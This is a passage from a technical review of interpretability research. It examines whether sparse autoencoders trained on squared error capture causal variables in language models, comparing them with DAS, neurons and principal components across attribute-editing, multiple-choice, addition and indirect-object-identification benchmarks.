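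DAS can undo the mixing, at least for these cities. It scored about 95% in each of the first seven layers, then declined as the information moved away from the city token. But the training and test pairs use the same 40 cities, and a rotation of 768 coordinates could fit details specific to so few. In Llama2-7B, where the test cities were new, multi-task DAS changed the continent 69% of the time. Comparing an SAE trained on general text with DAS's 95% therefore favors DAS.

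Reconstruction error explains most of the SAEs' shortfall against neurons in this test, but not their much larger shortfall against DAS. If the masks are crude, an SAE's accuracy on country questions should roughly equal the model's accuracy after reconstruction without a swap. At layer 5, the OpenAI SAE got 88% and 91% of the country questions right for the two targets. After reconstruction alone, 88% of the model's answers about country and 90% of its answers about continent were correct. The Bloom SAE got 79% right for both targets, compared with 77% and 86% after reconstruction alone. At layer 1, where the Bloom SAE reconstructs much less accurately, its accuracies drop to 49% and 52%, compared with 56% and 47% after reconstruction alone.

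### One mask for neurons, principal components and latents

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues largely removed reconstruction error by adding back, after each swap of latents, the part of the base activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. They used public SAEs (Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-2B and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B). They trained the same kind of mask over neurons, principal components and SAE latents, while DAS learned a subspace with an eighth as many dimensions as the activation.

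The RAVEL part of MIB has questions about the country, continent and language of cities. Gemma answered 70.5% of them correctly and Llama 66.5%, and the benchmark leaves out the questions they got wrong. Half of the source texts are questions about a different attribute, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences. At each layer, MIB tests the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and keeps the better one. The table gives the average score over layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets.

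| Units | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
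| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Averaged across layers, SAE latents score 1 to 4 points below neurons and 8 to 11 points below DAS. The gap with neurons is small but appears in all six columns. It mostly remains at the best layers, although for Gemma the SAE scores one point above neurons on both continent and language.

These averages alone don't show how much the SAE masks achieved. Suppose that 28% of city pairs share a continent, 8% share a language and almost none share a country. Swapping nothing would then score 64% for continent, 54% for language and 50% for country, and the SAE averages are within a point of these scores in every column. If the true shares are similar, the SAE masks separated attributes only at their better layers, and even there only slightly for country and language.

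Principal components are the most useful comparison for the mismatch claim. PCA here only rotates the activation, so it loses no information, and the mask can choose among all the components. It still scored 3 to 6 points below neurons and 1 to 3 points below SAE latents in the layer averages. Lost information therefore can't fully explain why an alternative set of units does worse than neurons.

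Reconstruction error may still lower the SAEs' Cause scores, because any signal for France in the restored error competes with the signal for Japan. PCA has no such error, yet it did slightly worse.

PCA also minimizes squared error, but without sparsity, and its components separated attributes poorly even when all of them were available. This supports the idea that variance is a bad guide to causal structure. The SAEs did slightly better than PCA, which is evidence against blaming sparsity alone. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since PCA was fit to task data and the SAEs were trained on general text.

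Why neurons do better than either is less clear. One possibility is that a mask can achieve partial separation by picking from many mixed units. Suppose that swapping unit $i$ transfers a fraction $a_i$ of the country signal and $b_i$ of the continent signal, and that each set of fractions sums to 1 over all units. Swapping a set of units $S$ then transfers

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i \ \text{ of the country signal and } \ \sum_{i \in S} b_i \ \text{ of the continent signal.}$$

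A mask can raise the first sum relative to the second by choosing units with a high ratio of $a_i$ to $b_i$. Thousands of neurons provide a wide range of ratios to choose from, and a few large principal components provide fewer. A single Paris latent that carries all of both signals leaves no choice. But the fractions vary between pairs of cities while the mask stays the same, so this method can achieve only limited separation of attributes.

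### Dictionaries with random directions

A respectable score doesn't show that an SAE has learned attribute latents if a mask can get some separation from units that weren't designed to separate anything. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by running a version of RAVEL on SAEs with random parts. In the frozen-decoder version, each latent keeps its random initial direction, and training changes only the encoder and offsets. In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts its threshold and direction. In the soft-frozen version, the direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction.

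The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs. Variance explained is for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the other columns are disentangle scores.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72% | 51% | 53% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 73% | 51% | 52% |
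| Frozen encoder | 48% | 64% | 49% | 49% |
| Frozen decoder | 43% | 56% | 49% | 49% |

At layer 12, the soft-frozen dictionary edited attributes as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that causal editing scores can't distinguish a learned decomposition from one based on random directions. They calculate that the chance that a given feature direction falls within the permitted range of any latent is below $10^{-315}$.

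The soft-frozen directions are less random than that calculation makes them seem. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A random start in 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so the latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a country direction. That is enough for a swap to change the country attribute substantially. The rest of the latent's direction is noise that other latents may partly cancel.

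Tighter limits support this reading. With a minimum similarity of 0.9, the free component has a length of at most 0.44, and the score was 71%. With a minimum of 0.95, the length is at most 0.31, and the score was 68%. With no free component, the score fell to 55–59%, depending on the type of SAE and how the researchers drew the random directions. Learning useful directions adds about 13 to 17 points at this layer. Random directions with a trained mask still score a few points above 50%, so an SAE's score needs comparing with that baseline, not just with 50%.

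Better reconstruction didn't reliably mean better editing. The soft-frozen dictionary explained 7 percentage points less of the variance than the trained one but scored no lower. A frozen decoder whose directions were drawn to match the spread of real activations explained more of the variance than the frozen encoder (57% against 48%) but scored lower (55% against 64%). Reconstruction and editing were also only loosely related in Kendiukhov's telescope dictionaries. All these dictionaries minimise squared error, so comparing them can't show what a different objective would achieve.

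A rival explanation is that SAEs use too few latents at once, which can be tested by varying L0, the average number of active latents per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that a suitable L0 for Gemma-2-2B is roughly 200. The trained BatchTopK SAE scored between 72 and 74% as L0 rose from 160 to 320, so the limit on active latents was no longer an obvious obstacle in that range. Each of these scores comes from a single training run, and scores at an L0 of 160 varied by about 5 points between runs.

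At the other two layers, all the dictionaries scored close to 50%. A trained SAE could score 51% there because it is a bad dictionary, because the attributes can't be separated, or because the model no longer uses them at the city token. Deciding between these explanations would require a DAS score for the same layer and prompts. On their own, these scores aren't evidence of city latents.

### Separate latents with overlapping effects

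A city's attributes are all tied to its name, so it is hard to tell whether a swap fails because of entity latents or for a more general reason. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied concepts that can vary independently. They generated sentences from a grammar that sets voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could make these properties independent or correlate a chosen pair, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using about 383,000 sentences, and also tested public SAEs.

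Most latents tracked only one property, but each property was spread over many latents. A classifier kept benefiting from more latents until it had at least 10. If country is similarly spread out in a dictionary, swapping a few country latents would leave much of the signal behind and give low Cause with high Isolation. The Llama2-7B SAE has this pattern for every city attribute except country. The pattern can arise even if the dictionary has no missing directions and no city latents.

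Public SAEs trained on ordinary text identified the properties about as well as most SAEs trained on the generated sentences. Concentrating the training data on the relevant concepts therefore helped little, which is further evidence that their rarity isn't the main obstacle. Classifiers trained with labels did much better than any of the SAEs. When two properties were correlated above 0.5 in the training data, most methods, including the classifiers, got worse at telling them apart, and a city's country and continent are even more strongly related.

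Mueller, Lee and colleagues then steered the model with individual latents. They chose each latent by how strongly it influenced a classifier for the property at the model's last layer, rather than by its correlation with the input. Steering one property generally changed several, even with SAEs trained on data in which the properties were independent. Yet the latents acted on separate subspaces, so the interference must arise at least partly in how the rest of the model responds. For example, steering a text towards science might make emotional words less likely, which would also change its sentiment.

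Low Isolation can therefore occur even when each latent represents only one thing. Multi-task DAS can avoid some of this interference because it trains its directions to reduce side effects, which SAE training does not do. However, steering is a harsher test than an interchange intervention because it can set a latent to values that never occur in practice, while an interchange intervention uses values from a real activation.

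### Do the swaps point to city latents?

RAVEL's two splits allow a rough test, although Huang and colleagues didn't design them for it. An SAE can't have a dedicated latent for a city that was absent from its training data, so it must build that city from shared latents. If city latents are the problem, Isolation should be lower for familiar cities than for unseen ones. Cause should be higher, because a classifier trained on familiar cities can pick out their latents, which then take every attribute along. The SAE's scores were:

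| Target | Cause, unseen cities | Cause, familiar cities | Isolation, unseen cities | Isolation, familiar cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 70% | 75% | 40% | 29% |
| Continent | 15% | 29% | 83% | 66% |
| Time zone | 14% | 27% | 91% | 66% |
| Longitude | 21% | 27% | 93% | 88% |
| Latitude | 17% | 18% | 92% | 87% |
| Language | 5% | 5% | 92% | 89% |

The SAE lost 17 points of Isolation on continent and 25 on time zone, while DAS lost 8 and 6, as we would expect if the SAE had city latents. But the scores for latitude and language hardly changed, although city latents should affect those attributes too. Averaged over all six attributes, the SAE and DAS each lost 11 points, and DAS has no latents for familiar cities that could explain its loss. The familiar cities also came with new prompts, and the researchers chose the number of swapped latents separately for each split. Either difference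 could have produced the changes in continent and time zone.

The entity half of the claim therefore remains possible, but attribute editing gives it no distinctive support. The best evidence for it is the country attribute in Llama2-7B, where the SAE changed several attributes together even though multi-task DAS could mostly separate them. But neurons fail in nearly the same way on that attribute, and most of the SAE's other failures in Llama2-7B involve too little change rather than too much.

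A mask trained with a strong penalty on the number of swapped latents would be more informative. Chaudhary and Geiger trained theirs without one, so nothing discouraged it from swapping irrelevant latents. It swapped 71% of active latents for country, but that is weak evidence of how many were necessary. If swapping one latent for Paris and one for Tokyo changed the country, continent and language together, the dictionary would have city latents in the sense that the mismatch claim requires. If changing the country took a dozen latents, each active on many cities, the bundling of these attributes would need an explanation other than city latents.

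## Circuit and reasoning-task benchmarks

The variables in the tasks below combine much more freely than a city's country and continent, and none of them is a fact about an entity. If SAEs still fall short on these tasks, latents for whole entities can't be the full explanation.

### Which name completes the sentence

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The task's three variables are the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and position, which records which of the two names comes first. Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit, or group of components that work together, that does this task in GPT-2 Small. They described it in terms of attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice.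 Others pass on John's name and position as a signal not to copy that name, and heads called name movers then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this circuit to build a supervised dictionary as a standard for SAEs. They averaged a head's activation over the prompts in which Mary is the indirect object and subtracted the average over all prompts. With one such vector for each value of each variable, the reconstruction is

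$$\hat h = \bar h + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}, \qquad u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}\big] - \bar h$$

To change Mary to another name, Makelov and colleagues subtracted one vector from the activation and added another. In more than 80% of cases, GPT-2 Small then predicted the same next token as it did with the activation from a prompt that contained the other name. The subject's name was a poor test, because the two predictions often agreed without any edit. The method's success depends on the choice of variables. When they described each prompt by its first, second and third name instead, the dictionary approximated the model poorly.

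These vectors also minimise squared error, or very nearly. With the other variables' vectors fixed, the best vector for Mary is the average of the activations in Mary's prompts after subtracting those vectors. If the other variables are independent of the indirect object, their vectors average to zero over those prompts, so the best vector is the difference of averages above. Minimising squared error can therefore give good causal directions when labels determine which vectors are active. An SAE minimises the same error, but it has to learn without labels which latents should be active on which prompts.

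### Sufficiency, necessity and editing

Makelov and colleagues ran three tests on groups of heads in the circuit. The sufficiency test replaces the heads' activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains. The necessity test replaces the activations with their average plus the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. If the model does better with this replacement than with the average alone, the dictionary has missed something useful.

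The editing test uses a base prompt and a source prompt that differ in one variable. It allows $k$ changes, each of which removes a latent active on the base or adds one active on the source, and looks for the changes that bring the base activation closest to the source activation:

$$\min_{|R|+|A|\,\le\, k}\;\Big\lVert\, h_b - \sum_{i\in R} z_i d_i + \sum_{i\in A} z'_i d_i - h_s \Big\rVert_2$$

Here $R$ and $A$ are the removed and added latents, $d_i$ are their directions, and $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are their strengths on the base and source. A greedy search finds an approximate solution. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same token as it does with $h_s$ itself.

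A dictionary with one latent for every combination of names and position would pass this test by replacing everything at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Such a dictionary is unlikely here because their 216 names give about 93,000 combinations, while their main SAEs had only 1,024 or 8,192 latents.

This test is more lenient than a learned mask because it selects latents separately for each prompt and uses the target activation to do so. It is stricter in one respect, because it selects latents by squared distance rather than by their effect on the output. It could therefore select a large latent that doesn't affect the answer over a small one that determines it.

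In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with the standard L1 penalty on either IOI prompts or general web text. The task-trained SAEs reconstructed the activations worse than the supervised dictionary, though not disastrously. With 2 to 6 changes, they could edit position and, to a small extent, the indirect object. The SAEs trained on web text had worse reconstructions and often needed 32 or more changes for a noticeable effect, which sometimes meant replacing almost the whole reconstruction. They edited about as well as task-trained SAEs with directions frozen at random initial values.

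Sentences like the one about Mary and John are rare on the web, which could plausibly explain this difference. If so, that would support the first part of the mismatch claim. But the two kinds of SAE also differed in width, penalty and number of training examples, and Makelov and colleagues did not tune either kind exhaustively. In the web-text SAEs, between 20% and 90% of the latents almost never fired.

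A year later, the conference version of the same paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), reached a more favourable conclusion. It also evaluated top-k SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. On task data, both kinds were competitive with the supervised dictionary when an edit could remove one latent and add one. SAEs with the standard L1 penalty remained clearly worse.

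All these SAEs were trained to minimise squared error, so the improvement came from other changes. Top-k and gated encoders avoid the L1 penalty, which shrinks the activations of active features, and Makelov and colleagues also improved how they chose SAEs for editing. A squared-error dictionary came close to a supervised one, which is strong evidence against the mismatch claim, at least on this task.

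However, the top-k SAEs had unusually good conditions. Makelov and colleagues trained them on the task's own prompts and limited them to three active latents, the number of variables in the supervised dictionary. Researchers seldom know the right number for ordinary text. The main comparison also covers edits to the indirect object and position but not to the subject's name, the variable SAEs had the most trouble finding.

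### A strong name hides a weaker one

That trouble appeared in the query of one name mover, head 0 in layer 10. A head's query is the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head copies from. This one carries both names, and removing either name's information changes the model's preference between "Mary" and "John" by about the same amount. The vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer on average than those for the subject.

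Makelov and colleagues looked for latents that fire for individual names. They scored each latent with F1, which is high only if the latent fires on most prompts with the name and on few prompts without it. Many of the SAEs had a latent with an F1 above 0.5 for every indirect object, but no SAE had more than 22 such latents for subjects. This held for dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, L1 penalties that varied by a factor of 100, and training runs of up to 6,000 epochs on 100,000 prompts. They call the effect feature occlusion.

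To test whether length was responsible, they subtracted part of the indirect object's vector from every activation and retrained the SAE:

$$h_\alpha = h - \alpha\,u_{\text{IO}}$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the SAEs learned more latents for subjects and fewer for indirect objects. This comes closer than correlational evidence to showing that SAEs learn a variable according to its size rather than its importance. But removing one name also removes its interference with the other, so the experiment changes more than relative size.

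Next they built a toy model containing only two sets of names. Each activation is a sum $u_i + v_j$, with $i$ and $j$ drawn at random. The vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ point in random directions in a 64-dimensional space, and their average lengths match those of the two sets of names in the real query. The SAEs easily found one latent for each of the longer vectors but had more difficulty with the shorter ones. Since the two sets were equally frequent, the difference in length must have caused this.

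The effect is weaker in the toy setting than in GPT-2 Small, though. It appeared when Makelov and colleagues required an F1 of at least 0.9, but faded and disappeared as they lowered the threshold. So the SAEs had latents for the shorter vectors, but these latents fired less precisely. In GPT-2 Small, most subjects had no matching latent even at a threshold of 0.5. The difference in length reproduces only a mild form of occlusion, and something else in the real activations must make it worse.

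A shortage of latents can't explain occlusion, because about 430 would cover both sets of names. The L1 cutoff can't explain it alone either. If the two strengths are $a$ and $b$, with $a$ slightly larger, a penalty between $2b$ and $2a$ turns off the weaker latent and leaves the stronger one active. That range is narrow, but occlusion persisted across penalties that differed a hundredfold.

Interference is another possible explanation. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/8, so each name adds noise when the other is read, and the longer vector adds more. A latent for the subject therefore has a weaker signal and more noise. This would explain why latents are imprecise in the toy model, but not why most subjects have no latent in the real model.

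A dictionary that lacks a latent for each subject could still hold that information across several latents. Makelov and colleagues report that many of their SAEs seem to have latents for small, overlapping groups of names. But attempts to edit the subject in the name movers' queries failed, so the lack of a latent for each subject seems to have limited causal control at this point in the circuit.

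Occlusion supports the idea that SAEs favor large variables over important ones. It doesn't show which part of the loss causes this, because a variable's size affects both the squared error and the L1 penalty. Training a top-k SAE on the same query and counting its latents for subjects would help separate the two effects.

### One variable spread over many latents

Position is another variable in the same query that SAEs handle badly. The task-trained SAEs used ten or more latents for it, though it has only two values and two latents should be enough. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same position and no other obvious similarity. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. Overfitting doesn't seem to be the whole cause, because SAEs trained from different random starts or on different prompts learned position latents that resembled each other more than chance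 would predict.

Their second toy model shows how such fragments can reduce the loss. Activations come from two overlapping clouds of equal size in 100 dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 2. Random noise around each centre has variance 1 in every direction. The only meaningful variable is which cloud a point belongs to. A clean dictionary has one latent along $\mu$ and another along $-\mu$, and SAEs with two latents learned roughly this solution for a range of L1 penalties.

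More latents allow a better solution. Makelov and colleagues drew 1,000 random points from the clouds, aimed one latent at each, and tuned only the scale of the encoder. This untrained dictionary had a lower total loss than the clean one at every penalty they compared. More training data wouldn't remove this advantage, because the comparison estimates the loss on the whole distribution, not on a particular training set. When they trained SAEs with many latents on the same clouds, the SAEs also learned many active latents.

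This happens because the meaningful variable accounts for little of the squared error. The average squared length of an activation is 104, of which the distance to the centre contributes 4 and the noise contributes 100. The axis through the two centres accounts for 5 of this total, including 1 from noise. Even if the clean dictionary reconstructs that axis perfectly, it leaves an error of 99, which extra latents can reduce by fitting noise.

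Such latents can still look like fragments of the variable. At Makelov and colleagues' largest encoder scale, about 17 of the 1,000 latents should fire on a typical point, and about 15 of these were aimed at points from the same cloud. A researcher inspecting one would see it fire on a small subset of one cloud, much like the position latents in GPT-2 Small.

Squared error produces this incentive even without an L1 penalty. If an SAE can use only one latent at a time, the clean dictionary removes at most 5 of the 104 units of squared error. With 1,000 latents aimed at random points, the best match for a new activation removes about 12. If a model's output depended only on the cloud, an SAE trained on squared error would still use its latents for differences that don't affect the output, and widening it would strengthen the incentive.

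This mechanism can produce the claimed mismatch, but its importance depends on what else the activations contain. The toy model is built so that everything except the variable is noise, whereas much of the rest of a language model's activations is information that other computations use and that a dictionary should represent.

How much over-splitting harms an edit also depends on how researchers choose latents. Makelov and colleagues' editing test can replace whichever position latent is active on a given prompt, so splitting position across several latents does little harm. A single learned mask would have to include all of those latents to keep Cause high. This difference may partly explain why the top-k SAEs did so well in the editing test.

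### Multiple-choice and science questions

MIB applies one learned mask to every prompt, so it is the stricter comparison. Two of its tasks use multiple-choice questions with four options. One task asks only for a colour that the prompt has already stated, and the other uses school science questions from the easier part of the ARC data set. The causal model for both tasks first finds the position of the correct option, from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter at that position.

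A swap can separate position from letter if the two prompts use different letters. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A, B, C and D and the correct one is fourth, while the source prompt labels them P, Q, R and S and the correct one is second:

| Variable swapped from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| None | D |
| Position | B |
| Letter | Q |

Mueller and colleagues also included pairs that differ only in the position of the correct option or only in the letters, and they averaged accuracy over all three kinds. The scores for position are below, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

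| Units | Colours, Gemma-2-2B | Colours, Llama-3.1-8B | Science, Gemma-2-2B | Science, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 76 (88) | 74 (84) |
| Neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 63 (80) | 69 (82) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 64 (81) | 72 (83) |
| SAE latents | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 54 (70) | 55 (67) |
| Full vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 43 (74) | 47 (72) |

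For position, SAE latents average 8 to 14 points below neurons and 19 to 26 below DAS. For cities, the gaps were 1 to 4 points and 8 to 11. So SAEs do worse, relative to the other methods, on position, which isn't an attribute of any entity, and city latents can't be the reason. The number of dimensions is also unlikely to be the reason, because DAS needed only 16 for position, compared with several hundred for a city's attributes.

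The SAE may also bundle an option's position with its letter. In ordinary text the fourth option is nearly always D, so training on such text does little to encourage separate latents for the two. DAS trains on pairs in which the position doesn't determine the letter. If this is the problem, the SAE should fail mainly when the letters differ between base and source, but the averaged scores don't show whether it does.

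At its best layer, the SAE scored lower than the full vector in all four columns. At first sight this is strange, since a mask could simply swap everything. But, as in the tests on cities, the base prompt's reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$ stays in place during every SAE swap, so swapping every latent gives

$$h' = \hat h_s + e_b = h_s + (e_b - e_s)$$

The result differs from the source activation by the difference between the two errors, so a mask over latents can't reproduce the full swap exactly, as a mask over neurons or principal components can. The SAE's low score is therefore more likely to come from some information about the answer's position that lies in $e$, where it continues to favour the base prompt's answer, than from a lack of information in the edited activation.

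The letter variable gives similar evidence. At the last layer, the final token has to contain the model's answer, so the full swap scores 100%. But on Gemma, SAE latents scored at most 90% at any layer for colours and 89% for science questions.

Poor mask training could also have lowered these scores, because a dictionary has many more latents than the activation has neurons and the colour task has only about 100 to 300 training examples. But the science task has about 9,000, and the SAE's best layer still scored 4 to 5 points below the full vector for position. Neurons and principal components beat the full vector by 6 to 11 points on the same questions with the same kind of mask. The missing information therefore probably explains part of the SAE's shortfall. A mask that could also swap the reconstruction error would test this directly.

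On the science questions, principal components averaged slightly higher than neurons for position and 10 to 17 points higher than SAE latents. PCA shares the SAE's squared error but not its sparsity limit or lost information, which suggests that those two differences, rather than squared error, explain the SAE's lower scores. The components did badly on the colour questions, probably because they came from too few examples. As with the cities, though, only PCA had the advantage of using data from the task.

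### Addition, and the tests without SAEs

For two-digit addition, the causal model adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and adds the carry to the tens digits. In Mueller and colleagues' example, the base is 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't. Replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

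On Gemma-2-2B, DAS averaged 31%, neurons 33% and SAE latents 32%, all of which Mueller and colleagues describe as at chance. At their best layers, the SAE scored 44% and DAS 35%, but this isn't evidence in favour of SAEs, because a comparison needs at least one method that finds the variable and none did. This may be because Gemma processes numbers one digit at a time.

The ranking of methods on Llama-3.1-8B (54% for DAS, 47% for neurons and 38% for SAE latents) is weak evidence about how well SAEs represent a carry. Half of the test pairs were designed so that the carry changes while much else stays fixed. In these pairs the tens digit of the answer changes whenever the carry does, so a method can score well by swapping the tens digit. On randomly chosen pairs, where this shortcut doesn't work, the attempt to locate the carry failed completely.

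MIB also includes the indirect-object task but has no SAE result for it, so its figures for that task can't confirm or contradict Makelov and colleagues' findings about SAEs. Mueller and colleagues tested only GPT-2 Small on this task, and the public SAEs they used were for Gemma and Llama. They tried to separate the subject's name from its position in four heads and measured the squared error in the predicted logit difference. The error for position was 2.20 with DAS and 2.22 with neurons, and the error for the name was 2.08 with DAS and 2.35 with neurons.

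MIB's other track, circuit localization, doesn't test SAEs either. Methods on this track rank attention heads, layers, neurons and the connections between them by their effect on a task, so their success is not evidence for or against SAE latents as the parts of a circuit.

### Circuits built from latents

The favourable evidence comes from studies that describe a circuit in terms of latents. In the indirect-object circuit, Makelov and colleagues found that the latents generally match what each head is known to do. Heads that detect repeated names have latents for the subject, and the outputs of the name movers have latents for the indirect object. Some latents trained on web text also make sense outside the task. One fires in the task when the indirect object begins with E, and in ordinary text it fires before words that begin with E and makes them more likely.

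These latents have causal effects as a group. Makelov and colleagues removed every latent whose best description had an F1 below a threshold, and then tried removing those above it. With a threshold of about 0.6, keeping only the latents above it often preserved much of the task-trained SAEs' performance, and removing them caused much of the performance loss that removing all task information would cause.

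Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) apply the idea more generally in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where the parts of a circuit are SAE latents. Mueller and colleagues adopt their measure of a circuit's faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, measured with only the circuit intact, with every component disabled, or with the whole model running. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit produces the same preference as the whole model. If a small set of latents achieves this, the dictionary must have captured information that the model uses, which counts against the idea that squared error makes SAEs discard it.

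However, faithfulness doesn't measure whether the latents separate one variable from another. If a circuit for naming the country contains a single latent for Paris, keeping that latent preserves the answer "France", so the circuit can be perfectly faithful. A dictionary of city latents can therefore yield faithful circuits and still fail at attribute editing.

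## Experiments that change the training objective

If squared error is the main reason SAEs miss causal variables, an SAE trained on a different loss should be better for editing attributes. The theory predicts that a loss based on the model's output would make the dictionary keep weak directions that affect that output, which would raise Cause. This loss should do little to remove latents that represent whole cities, because the limit on active latents favours them however accuracy is measured. Changing how sparsity is imposed should raise Isolation instead.

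### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end (e2e) SAEs, whose loss compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The model runs once with the original activation $h$ and once with the SAE's output $\hat h$ in its place, and training minimises the KL divergence between the two output distributions, plus a sparsity term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(h)\,\|\,p(\hat h)\big) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

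This loss does not require $\hat h$ to resemble $h$. A variant called e2e+ds ("ds" for "downstream") also penalises squared error in the activations of later layers. Compared with ordinary SAEs, these dictionaries explained more of the model's performance with fewer latents in total and fewer active at once.

Chaudhary and Geiger included both variants in their test on 40 cities in GPT-2 Small. The table gives their results, as percentages, when the target is country.

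| Units | Layer 1: country changes | Layer 1: continent stays | Layer 1: score | Layer 5: country changes | Layer 5: continent stays | Layer 5: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 98 | 91 | 94 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 97 | 49 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 88 | 53 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 79 | 48 | 64 |
| e2e SAE | 84 | 24 | 54 | 66 | 22 | 44 |
| e2e+ds SAE | 86 | 33 | 59 | 66 | 22 | 44 |

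Neither e2e SAE variant scores close to DAS, and both score well below neurons. The OpenAI SAE is a poor comparison because it uses a top-k encoder. Compared with the Bloom SAE, which has the same kind of encoder as the e2e SAEs, they score 11 and 16 points higher at layer 1 and 20 points lower at layer 5.

The gain at layer 1 comes entirely from Cause, while the continent stays the same less often than with the Bloom SAE. The theory predicts this if training on outputs preserves the country but leaves it bundled with the continent. However, the Bloom SAE is a weak baseline at this layer, since its reconstruction alone destroys about half of the model's knowledge of cities. The comparison also isn't controlled, because Chaudhary and Geiger used published dictionaries, whose makers chose their own widths, sparsity levels and training data. At layer 1, the share of latents active on a city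 ranged from 2.0% in the Bloom SAE to 3.4% in the e2e SAE.

The e2e dictionaries may damage the model's knowledge too, but the published figures for layer 1 are hard to trust. After reconstruction without a swap, the model supposedly answered 67% of country questions and 35% of continent questions correctly with the e2e SAE, and 1% and 0% with e2e+ds. Yet when the target was continent, swaps through the e2e+ds dictionary left the country correct 82% of the time. A dictionary that had erased the cities could hardly do that. The reconstruction losses for the continent data, 2,576 and 2,318, are also identical at layers 1 and 5, which looks like a copying error. And the two variants appear in a different order in the two tables, so it isn't certain which figure belongs to which. (The layer 5 scores in the table above are safe from this problem because both variants scored the same.)

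The results at layer 5 are more informative. Reconstruction with the e2e dictionaries preserved 83% and 84% of the country answers, compared with 77% for the Bloom SAE, even though the e2e dictionaries had about 2.5 times the squared error. Chaudhary and Geiger call this weak evidence that the output loss helps to preserve the model's abilities. So the output loss probably worked as intended at this layer, but attribute editing was still worse.

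With the e2e SAEs, accuracy on country questions fell from about 84% after reconstruction alone to 66% after a swap, while with the Bloom SAE it was about the same in both cases. One possible reason is that the output loss is computed only on combinations of latents that occur in real text, and a swap creates a new combination. An ordinary SAE's decoder turns a mixture of two cities' latents into roughly a mixture of two real activations, but an e2e SAE's reconstructions may not lie close to real activations.

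These results are evidence against blaming squared error in particular. They are weaker evidence about output-based losses in general, because ordinary text seldom depends on a city's continent.

### Nested dictionaries

The nested dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE have sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, which are either fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch, according to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). If $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, the main loss is

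$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h - \hat h_{m_i} \rVert_2^2$$

This makes feature absorption expensive. Suppose the smallest prefix contains a latent for Europe, with direction $f_1$, but the latent for France comes later and adds $f_2$. On a French city, absorption of degree $\delta$ lowers the Europe latent's strength to $1-\delta$. The full dictionary still reconstructs perfectly, but the prefix has an error of

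$$\lVert \delta f_1 + f_2 \rVert^2 = 1 + \delta^2$$

An ordinary SAE pays nothing for absorption, whereas a Matryoshka SAE pays $\delta^2$ on every French city.

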